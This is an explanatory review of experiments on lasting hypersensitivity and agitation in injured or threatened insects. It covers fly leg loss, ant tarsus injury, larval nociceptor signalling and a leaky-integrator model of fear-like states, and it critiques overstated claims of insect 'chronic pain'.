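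The effect sizes in the jumping tests were 0.15 to 0.20, which Prokhorenko and Smyth call moderately large. If these figures are on the usual scale for their statistical test, the treatment accounted for about 15–20% of the variation between flies. Many flies did not jump, and a few rolled over or seemed to have seizures. The researchers also trained a statistical model to tell injured flies from sham controls by their behaviour over a minute, and it classified 80% correctly. It classified 82% of injured flies with less Stim as uninjured, and 71% of those with less Orai.

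Another problem is that Prokhorenko and Smyth counted each fly as a separate data point, although 10 to 12 flies shared a chamber. If one fly's jump startles its neighbours, there is less evidence than the number of flies suggests. Khuong and colleagues avoided this by treating each group of ten as one data point. Their results agree with Prokhorenko and Smyth's, so the basic finding that leg loss makes flies jump at 38°C looks solid.

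### Ants that lose part of a leg

Vorjans and colleagues adapted the method for black garden ants in November 2026. Ants do not jump from heat, so the researchers measured how fast the ants walked and how much of the time they moved as the surface warmed to 42°C. The researchers cut off the tarsus, the last part of the leg, in 100 ants. In another 100, they touched the tarsus with a soldering iron at 150°C for ten seconds. They anaesthetised and handled a third group of 100 but did not injure them.

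Four days later, the ants with a missing tarsus sped up at 36°C, while the controls did so only at 38°C. The injured ants also started to spend more time moving at 38°C, while the controls did so at 40°C. Both measures indicate allodynia. Unlike the flies, the ants also showed some hyperalgesia. After one day, their speed rose more steeply than the controls' between 38°C and 42°C, but this difference had gone by day 4.

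The species may differ, but the studies also measured different behaviours. The ant result is based on walking speed, which can rise gradually in an animal that is already moving, while the fly studies counted separate jumps. The hyperalgesia is also the weaker of the two ant results. It appeared in walking speed but not in time spent moving on day 1, and it changed somewhat when the researchers reanalysed the data to account for repeated tests on the same ants. They could match groups of ants across days but not individuals.

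The results for burned ants were more confusing. On day 4, they began to move more at a lower temperature than the controls did, but sped up only at a higher temperature than the controls. Some were still limping after a day, and 70 of the 100 survived to day 4, compared with 85 of those with a missing tarsus and 87 controls. The test depends on walking, so it works poorly on ants that can hardly walk, and we can learn little from the burned ants about whether different injuries lead to the same hypersensitivity.

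Vorjans and colleagues also let intact ants choose between a floor at room temperature and a heated one, a test that neither fly study included. The ants slightly preferred 32°C to room temperature, but when the heated side was at 38°C they spent only 39% of their time there. Intact flies might also avoid 38°C if they had somewhere else to go. In that case 38°C would be mildly noxious to them, and the injured flies' response would be closer to hyperalgesia than to allodynia. The injured flies would still be hypersensitive, but it would be wrong to call the temperature "normally harmless".

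The ant experiment makes it more likely that lasting sensitization after injury is common among insects. Because it did not examine GABA neurons or any other mechanism, it provides no evidence that central disinhibition is always the cause.

### A lower threshold or a lasting state

Persistence is the first thing to look for in an emotion state, but it can take two forms. One is a lasting change in threshold, the temperature at which a fly jumps. The other is a state that stays active after the stimulus has gone and changes what the fly does before the next one. A hypersensitivity that lasts three weeks could be only a change in threshold, like a smoke alarm that goes off more easily but is silent between fires, rather than one that keeps ringing after the smoke has cleared.

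The fly experiments show a lasting drop in threshold. When the GABA neurons die, the nerve cord loses part of its inhibition, and Khuong and colleagues regard the loss as irreversible. Nothing needs to stay active to keep the threshold low. Even the calcium signal in the astrocytes is almost gone before the hypersensitivity peaks.

The timing also differs from that of a leaky integrator, which peaks just after the last input. Heat hypersensitivity is absent for the first two days, peaks after about a week and is not known to return to normal. This resembles gradual damage more than a fading signal.

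An injured fly could also have a lasting emotion-like state, but the experiments did not test for one. Both fly protocols end while the surface is still hot, so they cannot show whether injured flies stay agitated longer than intact flies after the heat is gone. Injured flies walk at normal speed, but this is only weak evidence against constant agitation, because an animal can walk normally while in a bad state.

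The University of Sydney announced the 2019 study in a press release, *Thwack! Insects feel chronic pain after injury*, which said the work proves that insects experience chronic pain, defined as pain that continues after the original injury has healed. The experiments measured jumps during a few minutes of heat. They did not measure whether anything unpleasant continued between tests or establish that the heat itself felt painful. A person with allodynia may feel nothing wrong until something touches the skin. *Spinal TRPA1 Contributes to the Mechanical Hypersensitivity Effect Induced by Netrin-1* warns that even in rats, hypersensitivity to a test stimulus need not come with ongoing pain.

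Greg Neely, who led the research, was more careful in the same press release. He explained that the usual term for non-human animals is "nociception" and that he used "pain" for simplicity. The release mostly put quotation marks around "pain" when he applied it to flies, but Cosmos' *Insects experience chronic pain* printed the same remarks without them. Smithsonian magazine's *Study Finds Insects Can Experience Chronic Pain* reported that pain lingers throughout the insects' lives, and described the hot plate as a hot room that injured flies tried to leave.

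Neely said that the flies stay hypersensitive for the rest of their lives, but the team last tested them on day 21, when they were four weeks old, and fruit flies can live for about two months in a laboratory. Permanent hypersensitivity is a reasonable prediction if the dead neurons are not replaced, but the team did not observe it. The phrase "chronic pain" appears in the paper as well as in the press. Khuong and colleagues usually write of a "neuropathic pain–like state", but they also call their paper the "first description of long-lasting chronic pain in the fly".

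### Tests that injured flies have not had

The evidence for scalability is incomplete. Flies jump more on a hotter surface, but intact flies do this too, so this shows only that the response to heat is graded. If the hypersensitivity itself is scalable, a worse injury should lower the threshold further or for longer. Both fly studies used a single injury, the loss of one middle leg. Researchers could test this fairly easily by comparing flies that had lost a tarsus, a whole leg or two legs, as long as they checked that the flies could still jump.

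Jumping off a hot surface shows negative valence only in the weak sense that any withdrawal reflex does. *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents* describes a more demanding test, conditioned place preference, in which an animal receives a pain-relieving treatment in one chamber and later chooses where to spend its time. If the animal is in constant pain, relief should make that chamber attractive. In the rat study of ongoing pain, for example, the animals received salt solution in one chamber and, four hours later, the drug clonidine in another.

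A version for flies could pair a drug with an odour and test whether injured flies later approach the odour more than intact flies do. The comparison with intact flies is essential because a drug can be attractive for reasons unrelated to pain. If only the injured flies came to prefer the odour, that would be evidence of a continuing negative state that the drug relieves. Neither fly study included such a test.

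We still lack an experiment that gives injured flies a choice, but some of the necessary parts already exist. Jones and colleagues put uninjured flies in an arena where red light activated their nociceptors in two of the four quarters. The flies avoided those quarters and kept avoiding them for at least 30 seconds after the light went off. Jang, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Drosophila pain sensitization and modulation unveiled by a novel pain model*, gave flies a human receptor that makes nociceptors respond to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. The flies starved to death on food containing capsaicin, but fewer died if they also received anti-inflammatory painkillers or gabapentin, a drug for neuropathic pain. So flies can learn or at least remember for a short time where their nociceptors were active, and some human painkillers affect their behaviour.

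Generalization is also largely untested. The spread of hypersensitivity to the opposite leg is not enough to show it, because the fly is still making the same escape response through a circuit that has lost inhibition on both sides. Vorjans and colleagues point out that a mechanical injury made their ants more sensitive to heat, a different kind of stimulus. Losing a leg also made the flies more sensitive to heat, but a cut that kills inhibitory neurons could have this effect without changing anything else about the animal.

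In *Chronic pain induces generalized enhancement of aversion*, rats with chronic pain in one part of the body developed a stronger aversion to painful stimuli elsewhere on the body. The researchers paired each of two chambers with a laser of a different strength and measured which chamber the rats avoided, rather than measuring only how quickly they pulled a paw away.

Khuong and colleagues describe the flies as being in a "heightened state of vigilance" and cite squid, which react more strongly to predators after an injury. But the flies' hypersensitivity to heat does not show that they are more vigilant towards anything else. A direct test would be to pass a shadow over injured and intact flies while they feed and see whether the injured ones leave sooner or stay away longer.

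## Where damage signals go, from sensory neuron to brain

The neurons that die after a fly loses a leg are in the ventral nerve cord, but headless flies do not run or jump away when researchers activate the nociceptors on their abdomen. It is therefore unclear how much of a fly's lasting response to harm depends on its brain. This matters for the four-property account because Anderson and Adolphs define an emotion state as a state of the central nervous system, so a change confined to sensory neurons in the skin would not count, however long it lasted.

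Biologists know the first part of the route best in larvae, the worm-like young of the fly. A larva's central nervous system has only about 10,000 neurons.

### Burning a larva

A larva's main nociceptors, the class IV neurons, branch under the skin across the whole body. Some wasps lay their eggs inside larvae. When a wasp presses its egg-laying tube against a larva's skin, the larva bends into a C shape, rolls sideways like a corkscrew and then crawls away quickly. Heat, hard pokes and irritating chemicals also make larvae roll, which is easy to tell from ordinary crawling. According to *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, circuits in the nerve cord are enough to drive this escape, although signals also reach the brain, which can modify the response. Larvae seem to differ from adult flies in this respect.

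*Drosophila as a Model to Study the Mechanism of Nociception* describes how researchers study sensitization by anaesthetising larvae with ether, sticking them to a microscope slide with double-sided tape and shining ultraviolet light on their backs. The larvae recover for a day, and the researchers then touch each one with a heated probe. The atmosphere blocks this wavelength of ultraviolet light, so the injury is not quite the same as sunburn. Hale, Beauchemin and colleagues (2025) point out in *RNA Sequencing Dataset of Drosophila Nociceptor Translatomic Response to Injury* that the light badly damages the skin, but the nociceptors underneath seem to keep their shape.

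Uninjured larvae do not roll when touched with a 38°C probe, but about 70% do 24 hours after the burn, when this allodynia peaks. Hyperalgesia, the heightened response to noxious heat, peaks at about eight hours and is gone by 24 hours. A single signal that rose and faded would make the larvae more sensitive to mild and noxious heat at the same time, so the burn probably sets off at least two processes.

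### Three signals that reach the same neurons

The first signal that biologists linked to the allodynia was tumour necrosis factor (TNF), a protein that also contributes to inflammation and pain sensitivity in mammals. Damaged skin cells release it, and it acts on receptors in the class IV neurons. Jo, Im and colleagues (2017), in *Drosophila caspase activity is required independently of apoptosis to produce active TNF/Eiger*, showed that skin cells can release TNF without dying. A dose of 8 millijoules per square centimetre killed no skin cells but still caused some allodynia. Mutant larvae without an enzyme that carries out cell death kept their skin cells even after a stronger burn, but still became hypersensitive.

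The skin cells do need Dronc, an enzyme that normally starts cell death and also seems to help them produce active TNF. Dronc is a caspase, like the enzymes that break down GABA neurons after a fly loses a leg. In adults, caspases seem to cause allodynia by killing neurons, but in larvae Dronc can cause it without killing any cells.

TNF also changes gene activity in the nociceptors. When Jo and colleagues made class IV neurons produce their own TNF, 49 genes became at least twice as active. Reducing the activity of one of these genes, *E(z)*, weakened the allodynia. *E(z)* encodes an enzyme that helps control other genes, so a brief signal from the skin could alter the neuron for some time.

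Tachykinin is a neuropeptide related to substance P, which transmits pain signals in mammals. Im, Takle and colleagues (2015) found in *Tachykinin acts upstream of autocrine Hedgehog signaling during nociceptive sensitization in Drosophila* that reducing tachykinin in all neurons cut the share of burnt larvae that rolled at 38°C from 70% to about 20%. Unburnt larvae with reduced tachykinin still responded normally to noxious heat. Reducing the tachykinin receptor in the class IV neurons alone also weakened the allodynia. Extra copies of the receptor in those neurons made uninjured larvae roll at normally harmless temperatures.

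The class IV neurons also make Hedgehog, a protein best known for its role in embryonic development. After a burn, they release it and then respond to it themselves. To find the order in which the signals act, Im and colleagues switched on one signal in uninjured larvae while blocking another. Extra tachykinin receptors no longer caused allodynia when they blocked the response to Hedgehog, but switching on the Hedgehog pathway still caused it when they blocked the tachykinin receptor. Tachykinin must therefore act before Hedgehog. TNF acts in parallel with both.

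In recordings from unburnt larvae, the class IV neurons began to fire faster at about 39°C. A day after a burn, they did so at about 31°C. Without the tachykinin receptor, the burn had little effect on their firing. At least part of the sensitization therefore occurs in the sensory neurons. A stronger signal from these neurons could be enough to make a larva start rolling at a lower temperature, even if the nerve cord is unchanged.

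The brain may still be involved. Im and colleagues found no tachykinin in the class IV neurons but plenty in brain cells, some of which have fibres that run next to the endings of the class IV neurons in the nerve cord. The brain is therefore the likely source, but this isn't proven, because they reduced tachykinin in every neuron rather than in the brain alone. Even if the brain is the source, the lasting change could be elsewhere, such as in the cells that tachykinin acts on.

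The burn also makes larvae more sensitive to mechanical force. In *Duox mediates ultraviolet injury-induced nociceptive sensitization in Drosophila larvae*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2018) found that larvae with only one working copy of the gene for the enzyme Duox became less hypersensitive to both heat and force. Class IV neurons detect both heat and force, so one change in these neurons could produce both effects, which can look like a state generalizing from one kind of stimulus to another.

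### How the hypersensitivity ends

The insulin receptor affects how long the hypersensitivity lasts. Larvae with poorly functioning insulin receptors respond normally to a 43°C probe before a burn and show normal hyperalgesia eight hours after it. But they are still hypersensitive after 24 hours, when other larvae have recovered. The same happens in larvae whose insulin-producing cells are silenced, which resembles type 1 diabetes, and in larvae raised on a high-sugar diet, which resembles type 2. People with diabetes often develop hypersensitive nerves, so these larvae may be a useful model of their condition.

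Reducing the receptor in the sensory neurons prolongs the hypersensitivity, but reducing it in muscle, fat or blood cells does not. Restoring it only in the sensory neurons of mutant larvae brings back the normal recovery. Burnt larvae with an always-active version of the receptor are less sensitive than usual at the eight-hour peak. The receptor therefore seems to help turn the hypersensitivity off.

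These results make persistence weaker evidence for an emotion state. Changing one receptor in the sensory neurons can make hypersensitivity last much longer without directly changing the brain. An experimenter who saw only the behaviour could easily conclude that some larvae stay frightened longer than others.

### A loop that strengthens with use

A burn damages tissue, releases many chemicals and activates nociceptors, so it is hard to know what each contributes. In *A positive feedback loop between sensory and octopaminergic neurons underlies nociceptive plasticity*, Boivin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) activated the nociceptors without an injury. They gave larvae a light-sensitive channel in the class IV neurons and shone red light on the animals for five seconds every five minutes, from the embryo stage until they were five days old. They then turned on the light for 30 seconds and watched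 what the larvae did.

| | Unstimulated larvae | Stimulated larvae |
|---|---|---|
| Larvae that rolled | 42% | 98% |
| Average delay before rolling | 4.3 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Average time spent rolling | 2.7 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

The delay and the time spent rolling are averages for the larvae that rolled. According to *Nociception in fruit fly larvae*, a pair of neurons in the nerve cord drives rolling in an all-or-none fashion, so the percentage that rolled would not show a graded response on its own. The delay and duration show that these larvae also rolled sooner and for longer.

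The stimulated larvae were more sensitive to real threats too. When the researchers poked them with a stiff filament, 66% rolled, compared with 38% of unstimulated larvae. The stimulated larvae also rolled more often and sooner when a drop of acid touched them.

The effect of stimulation depended on how often the pulses came. Pulses every 3, 5 or 15 minutes made larvae roll more, but pulses every 15 or 30 seconds made them roll less than unstimulated larvae. Pulses once a minute had little effect. Earlier research had linked the reduced response after constant stimulation to serotonin. A simple leaky integrator would not produce this pattern, because more frequent pulses would always give a higher total. Some other process must reduce the response when the pulses are too close together.

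The sensitization depends partly on octopamine, a chemical that does much the same job in insects as noradrenaline does in mammals. Boivin and colleagues propose that it works through a loop:

1. Class IV neurons excite a group of octopamine neurons in the nerve cord, called VUM neurons.
2. The VUM neurons release octopamine onto the endings of the class IV neurons.
3. The octopamine acts on a receptor called OAMB and makes the class IV neurons respond more strongly.
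4. The next noxious stimulus therefore excites the VUM neurons more, and they release more octopamine.

Several experiments support this. After repeated stimulation, the calcium response of class IV neurons to the dimmest light was about three times as large as in unstimulated larvae, although the neurons had not grown noticeably more branches. The response of VUM neurons to class IV activity was more than three times as large. When the researchers used RNA interference to reduce OAMB in the class IV neurons, 12% or 36% of stimulated larvae rolled, depending on the version of RNA interference, compared with 95% of those with normal OAMB.

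The team also activated octopamine neurons directly for a day. Activating those in the nerve cord, or mainly the VUM neurons, made larvae more sensitive to pokes and acid, so the nerve cord's octopamine neurons seem sufficient to cause this sensitization. Activating those in the brain had no significant effect.

Octopamine is only part of the explanation. The researchers also silenced the neurons that make octopamine, or the related chemical tyramine, each time they activated the nociceptors. About 59% of these larvae later rolled, compared with 86–89% of stimulated controls. The ones that did still rolled for longer than unstimulated larvae, so something else must prolong the rolling.

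The sensitization can outlast the stimulation by days. Larvae stimulated only during the second of the three larval stages still rolled more often and sooner when tested about two days later. The sensitization also scales to some extent with the duration of stimulation, since one day had a weaker effect than five. So a few kinds of neurons in the skin and nerve cord can produce a persistent, scalable response, and much of the explanation does not involve the brain.

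Other insects may store the effects of harm in different places. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* describes experiments on hornworm caterpillars, which strike at anything that pinches them. For at least 19 hours after one hard pinch, a much gentler touch was enough to provoke a strike. The nerve fibres that connect one segment of the nerve cord to the next responded more strongly after the pinch, but the sensory neurons from the pinched area did not. The change was therefore in the central nervous system, though not necessarily in the brain.

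### From the abdomen to the brain in adult flies

Class IV neurons are among the few sensory neurons that survive when a larva becomes an adult, and they regrow their branches over the abdomen. To learn what they do there, Jones and colleagues put a light-sensitive channel into one class of body-sensing neurons at a time, including those for touch and leg position. Only these abdominal nociceptors caused both rapid escape and lasting avoidance of the places where the light had been on.

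The team then fixed flies above a small floating ball and aimed a laser at one side of the abdomen. On average, the flies began to walk faster after a tenth of a second and jumped after about half a second. They ran straight ahead rather than turning away from the laser, so this quick escape does not seem to depend on which side is harmed.

Calcium recordings from five flies showed that the abdominal nociceptors respond to a 40°C probe but not reliably to a 25°C one. Squashing or puncturing the abdomen did not consistently activate them either. In adults, these neurons seem to detect mainly heat, so their signals may take a different route to the brain than signals sent after a leg injury.

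In a wiring map of the nerve cord, abdominal nociceptors make about 49% of their synapses onto ascending neurons, which run up to the brain. Touch bristles and leg-position sensors make less than 30% of their synapses onto ascending neurons and most onto local neurons in the cord. About 20 ascending neurons receive a disproportionate share of the nociceptors' synapses.

Jones and colleagues found three genetic drivers that label different sets of these ascending neurons, and activated each set with light.

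| Driver | Flies tested for avoidance | Effect of activation | Where the signals go |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS51024 | 441 | Faster walking and jumping | Circuits for rapid take-off |
| IS35283 | 286 | Faster walking | Circuits that control walking speed and direction |
| SS01159 | 275 | Faster walking and sustained avoidance | Brain areas involved in learned avoidance |

Quick escape and sustained avoidance therefore appear to use partly separate routes. The SS01159 neurons made flies avoid the lit areas, but the neurons that made them jump did not. The SS01159 neurons connect to dopamine neurons that help flies form memories of unpleasant events. An earlier study cited by Jones and colleagues found that activating the SS01159 neurons could teach flies to avoid something.

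The evidence for the avoidance route is weaker than the table suggests. The SS01159 driver labels about 60 ascending neurons, and the researchers traced the connections of only the six with the strongest input from the nociceptors, so some of the others could have caused the avoidance. The researchers also activated neurons but did not silence any. Their experiments show that activity in the labelled neurons is enough to cause avoidance, but not whether flies need it to avoid real heat. The case for two routes would be much stronger if flies with silenced SS01159 neurons could still jump from a hot probe but could not avoid the place where they met it.

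### Signals that come back down

The mammalian brain can adjust pain by sending signals from a region of the midbrain through the brainstem to the spinal cord, where they can weaken or strengthen incoming nociceptive signals. When *Descending control of nociception in insects?* appeared in 2022, biologists knew that insects could change their responses to harmful stimuli, but not whether the brain was responsible. In 2023, two teams in Japan reported that the brain can control these responses, at least in fruit fly larvae.

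Nakamizo-Dojo, Ishii and colleagues (2023), in *Descending GABAergic pathway links brain sugar-sensing to peripheral nociceptive gating in Drosophila*, found six neurons in the larval brain that release GABA onto the endings of the class IV neurons. When they silenced these six cells, 81% of larvae rolled after a poke, compared with 52–56% of controls. When they kept the cells active, 16% rolled, compared with 60–70% of controls. Activating the cells could also stop larvae that were already rolling in a solution of the substance that makes wasabi hot.

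Food can activate these neurons. When starved larvae eat glucose, brain cells detect it and trigger the release of insulin, which keeps the six neurons active and makes the larvae less likely to roll. A hungry larva that has just found food therefore keeps eating through a disturbance that might otherwise have made it flee. Sugar also reduces responses to pain in rats and human infants.

The other pathway uses drosulfakinin, a neuropeptide related to cholecystokinin, which helps regulate pain in mammals. Oikawa, Kondo and colleagues (2023), in *A descending inhibitory mechanism of nociception*, traced the pathway to two pairs of neurons in the larval brain. The pathway inhibits the Goro neurons, cells in the nerve cord that trigger rolling. Larvae without the peptide rolled sooner than normal at 42°C. Larvae without one of its receptors also rolled sooner at 42°C but responded normally at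 38°C, so they had hyperalgesia without allodynia.

In both cases, blocking a signal from the brain made uninjured larvae look hypersensitive, so researchers cannot tell from heightened responses alone where a change occurred. To locate it, they have to record from the neurons, as Im and colleagues did, or restore a missing gene in one type of cell at a time.

Signals from the brain also help organise the escape. *Feedback inhibition by a descending GABAergic neuron regulates timing of escape behavior* describes a pair of inhibitory neurons that help end the rolling so that the larva can crawl away. Jones and colleagues suggest that the adult brain does something similar, suppressing the kicking and grooming that headless flies show, so that an intact fly runs instead.

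The nerve cord can also adjust a response to circumstances. In *Neural circuits underlying context-dependent competition between defensive actions in Drosophila larvae*, Lehman, Barré and colleagues (2025) activated escape-promoting neurons in the larval nerve cord. After bending into a C shape, larvae went on to roll 70% of the time, but only 30% of the time if a puff of air hit them at the same moment. More of them then pulled in their heads instead. The researchers think the two responses compete in the nerve cord, only a couple of connections from the sensory neurons. Different responses to the same signal therefore need not depend on a state in the brain.

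### What each location can explain

A change in sensory neurons is enough to explain why an animal reacts to milder heat than before. The larval experiments show that this hypersensitivity can also last for days, grow with repeated stimulation and affect responses to heat, force and acid. It nearly has three of the four properties, although its generalization is weak because all these stimuli act through the same neurons and trigger the same rolling response. A better test of generalization would be whether a burnt larva also reacts more strongly to something its class IV neurons do not detect.

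Harm can also have lasting effects in the nerve cord, through mechanisms such as the octopamine loop in larvae and the loss of GABA neurons in adults. These changes occur in the central nervous system, but they still act mainly by making an existing escape response easier to trigger. The brain may only supply a peptide or allow the fly to jump.

Sustained avoidance is harder to explain this way. After the light went off, the flies that Jones and colleagues tested kept avoiding the quarters of the arena that had been lit. Any nociceptor firing that continued would have been the same in every quarter, so it could not have guided the flies away from particular ones. The flies walked only slightly more slowly than usual, so standing still does not explain the avoidance either. The central nervous system, most likely the brain, must have kept some record of where the stimulation happened.

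That record could be a memory of a place, a lasting aversive state or both. Putting food in the safe, unlit quarters could help distinguish them. Flies that had only learned where not to go should eat it normally as soon as the light went off, while flies in a lasting aversive state might ignore it for a while.

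## Lasting agitation after repeated overhead shadows

Gibson and colleagues had already run a similar food test in 2015, using a shadow as the threat. Their paper, *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state*, was the first study to look directly for the four properties in flies.

### The paddle and the food

The dark paddle imitated a predator passing overhead, and software tracked the flies in their enclosure. The enclosure kept the flies from leaving, so researchers could measure how long their agitation lasted.

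After repeated shadows, the flies walked faster, hopped more, and occasionally froze. In a film Caltech released, a fly walks back and forth and grooms until the shadow passes. It then jumps, holds its wings and legs still for about five seconds, and suddenly escapes. In the food test, the hungry flies ran around the arena before they returned to eat.

| Property | Result offered as evidence |
|---|---|
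| Scalability | Flies moved and hopped more after more shadows, and stayed off the food for longer |
| Persistence | Flies stayed agitated after the last shadow and did not go straight back to the food |
| Valence | Hungry flies left their food |
| Generalization | The shadows disrupted feeding as well as changing how the flies moved |

According to Caltech's account, the flies showed all four properties and a fifth, "trans-situationality", which means that an unrelated stimulus can cause the same response. The paper's summary lists only four and describes a single kind of threat.

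Some of the effects were small. Thornquist notes in *can flies feel fear*, a short review on a Harvard website, that only a small fraction of flies hopped and that a stronger threat made flies move only slightly more. The flies kept running or hopping for 10 to 20 seconds, and starved flies took nearly a minute to return to the food. Anderson told Caltech that the state can affect behaviour "for minutes after the threat has passed", which seems overstated given these figures.

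A small rise in average speed could hide larger changes in individual flies. If shadows make some flies run and others freeze, the frozen flies' zero speeds offset the runners' higher speeds in the average. A fly's response depends partly on what it was doing before the threat. According to *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, flies walking slowly when a threat appears are more likely to freeze than to flee.

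Faster walking is also ambiguous, because some of the extra walking after a shadow might be exploration rather than escape. In *Drosophila increase exploration after visually detecting predators*, de la Flor, Chen and colleagues (2017) put caged jumping spiders and mantises in the centre of an arena. The flies avoided the predators, even though their ancestors had lived in laboratories without any for decades. The flies also explored more after seeing a predator.

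The food test is more informative because a fly that leaves gives up food. Gibson told Vice that the flies left even though they were starving. But a restless fly would also leave a small patch of food, so the slow return is better evidence than the departure. According to Thornquist's figures, flies stop running well before they start eating again, so running cannot explain the whole delay.

Some of the delay may just be the time flies take to find the food again. More shadows probably drive them further away, which would lengthen the search even if they were no longer agitated. A useful comparison would be hungry flies that start equally far from the food but have not seen a shadow.

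### A quantity that builds up and leaks away

Gibson and colleagues found that they could model the flies' responses with a leaky integrator. In a simple version, call the stored quantity *S*. Between shadows, it decays at a rate proportional to its size:

d*S*/d*t* = −*S*/*τ*

The constant *τ* (tau) is the time in seconds it takes *S* to decay to about 37% of its starting value, so a larger *τ* means slower decay. Each shadow adds a fixed amount, *a*, to *S*.

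Suppose the shadows come Δ seconds apart. In that time *S* shrinks to a fraction *r* = e^(−Δ/*τ*) of what it was. Just after the first shadow, *S* equals *a*. Just after the second it equals *a* + *ar*, because the first contribution has shrunk and a new one has arrived. The third shadow makes it *a* + *ar* + *ar*². After *n* shadows, *S* is the sum of *n* such terms, which simplifies to:

*S* = *a*(1 − e^(−*n*Δ/*τ*)) / (1 − e^(−Δ/*τ*))

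Then the shadows stop. Suppose the fly returns to the food when *S* has fallen to a threshold *θ* (theta). If that takes *t* seconds, then *S*e^(−*t*/*τ*) = *θ*, and so:

*t* = *τ* ln(*S*/*θ*)

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from the fly data. They assume that *τ* is 20 seconds, the shadows are 3 seconds apart, *a* is 1 and *θ* is 0.5.

| Number of shadows | *S* just after the last one | Time until the fly returns |
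|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 13.9 seconds |
| 5 | 3.79 | 40.5 seconds |
| 10 | 5.58 | 48.2 seconds |
| Unlimited | 7.18 | 53.3 seconds |

One equation therefore produces both persistence and scalability, two properties that Anderson and Adolphs had linked. If *τ* were very short, both would disappear, because *S* would decay almost at once and would be about the same after ten shadows as after one.

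Varying the strength of a single shadow would test scalability more independently. A darker or larger shadow could add more to *S* and cause a stronger immediate response, even if *S* then decayed at once.

The model also makes predictions that don't follow from saying only that the flies became more afraid. The return time should level off as shadows are repeated, since *S* can never exceed *a*/(1 − *r*). It should also be shorter when the shadows are further apart. With the same illustrative figures, a fly returns 44 seconds after the last of five shadows if they were one second apart, 19 seconds if they were 30 seconds apart, and 15 seconds if they were one minute apart, which is almost as soon as after a single shadow.

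Anderson told Caltech that the flies' response seemed richer than a "robotic-like avoidance reflex". The response does outlast the shadow, but the equation for it is simple enough to program into a robot.

### What the model leaves open

The model could fit well whether *S* is activity in the brain, a chemical in the nerve cord or something outside the fly. For example, flies under mechanical threat release an odour that repels other flies. If shadows also trigger its release, the odour would build up in a closed arena with each pass of the paddle and then gradually disperse, so the air in the arena would be the leaky integrator. Flies in a group might also keep startling one another by hopping.

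Testing flies individually largely avoids these problems. In *Altered reactivity to threatening stimuli in Drosophila models of Parkinson's disease*, Kajtor, Billes and colleagues (2025) built an arena with 13 narrow tunnels and put one fly in each. The tunnels were 53 millimetres long and only 1.5 millimetres high, so the flies could walk but not jump or fly. A display on top showed 40 passing shadows in 40 minutes, each lasting two seconds. The intervals were irregular so that the flies could not learn to predict the next one.

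The researchers classified each response as stopping, slowing down, speeding up or not reacting. A fly counted as reacting only if its speed changed at a rate of at least 200 millimetres per second per second. In one group of control flies, 43% of the shadows made the fly stop. Flies therefore respond to a shadow even when no other flies are in the tunnel to startle them, which makes it less likely that the response in Gibson's arena was only a group effect. However, the single-fly study was designed mainly to compare the immediate reactions of genetically different flies, not to measure how long their agitation lasts.

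### Air puffs and dopamine

In 2009, Tim Lebestky and colleagues had already reported that flies kept walking after air puffs, and that this response grew with the intensity of the puffing. The puffs also made the flies startle more at an unrelated odour, which is better evidence of generalization than an interrupted meal.

Lebestky and colleagues also found that the response depends on a dopamine receptor called DopR. *Fly Stampede 2.0* describes flies with a defective receptor as hypersensitive to mechanical startle, with long bouts of hyperactivity. The receptor seems to restrain the response by acting in the ellipsoid body, a structure in the centre of the brain that helps control movement.

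In the leaky integrator, a bout could last longer because each puff adds more to *S*, because *S* decays more slowly, or because the threshold for calming down is lower. Experiments with a single puff cannot separate these causes, but varying the number of puffs could help. In the illustrative shadow example, doubling either *a* or *τ* increases the return time after one shadow from 14 to 28 seconds. After ten shadows, however, the return time is 62 seconds if *a* is doubled and 107 seconds if *τ* is doubled. Varying the number of puffs in flies without DopR could show whether dopamine mainly affects how strongly flies react to each puff or how quickly they calm down.

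Flies do not seem to have a single level of arousal that rises and falls as a whole, so "arousal" may be a misleading name for *S*. *The Neurotransmitters Involved in Drosophila Alcohol-Induced Behaviors* reports that losing the dopamine receptor DopR increases arousal after a startle but decreases arousal from sleep. *A Pair of Dopamine Neurons Target the D1-Like Dopamine Receptor DopR* found that DopR in the ellipsoid body promotes the restless walking that alcohol causes but suppresses the hyperactive walking that follows repeated mechanical stimulation.

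Kajtor and colleagues also ran the single-fly shadow test on flies with a mutation in this receptor, which they call Dop1R1. The mutants sped up after a shadow 25% less often than controls, and failed to react about 50% more often. So flies with a defective receptor seem to overreact to air puffs but underreact to shadows. If both threats fed into one state that dopamine restrained through this receptor, the mutants should have overreacted to both.

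The contradiction may have other explanations. The mutants in the shadow test walked about 20% more slowly than controls even before a shadow appeared, and they carried a different mutation from those in *Fly Stampede 2.0*. The shadow test also measured the start of the response, while the air-puff result concerns what happens afterwards. Blindness is an unlikely explanation, at least for the *Fly Stampede 2.0* mutants, which appeared able to see a looming shadow. Testing one mutant strain with both threats, and following each fly for several minutes, would show whether the contradiction is real.

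### Avoiding a harmless object

Air puffs can change a fly's choices as well as its speed. In *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons*, Masato Tsuji and two colleagues at the University of Tokyo glued flies to the tip of a needle and let them walk on a small floating ball surrounded by LED panels. They gave each fly ten puffs of air, one per second, and then showed it a black square to its left or right. As the fly walked, the square moved around it the way a real object would.

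Flies usually ignore a square of this size, which to a fly could be a mate or a distant predator. After the puffs, they turned so that the square was behind them. To score each fly, the researchers subtracted the distance it walked towards the square from the distance it walked away, then divided by the total distance. Walking faster without changing direction doesn't change the score, so restlessness alone cannot explain the result.

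The puffs were clearly aversive in the behavioural sense. When the researchers turned on the air only while a fly was heading in certain directions, the fly avoided those directions. This is better evidence of negative valence than a fly running off its food, because here the fly could choose where to go.

The avoidance appeared only after more than five puffs and lasted up to six seconds after they stopped, but not ten. A quantity that has to build up past a threshold and then decays could produce this pattern, and Tsuji and colleagues found a candidate in a cluster of 20 to 30 brain neurons. These neurons make tachykinin, the neuropeptide that also contributes to sensitization in burnt larvae. Calcium kept rising in most of them while the puffs continued and returned to its starting level about ten seconds after the puffs ended, but about 36% of the cells showed no rise.

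When the researchers silenced the cluster, the flies no longer avoided the square after air puffs. Activating a broader set of about 50 tachykinin neurons with light made flies avoid the square without any puffs. To test the cluster alone, they removed the wind-sensing part of the antennae. Flies without this part normally don't avoid the square after puffs, but these flies did when the puffs were combined with light. This is much better evidence for an internal state variable than a curve fitted to behaviour, because the researchers both measured the activity and changed it.

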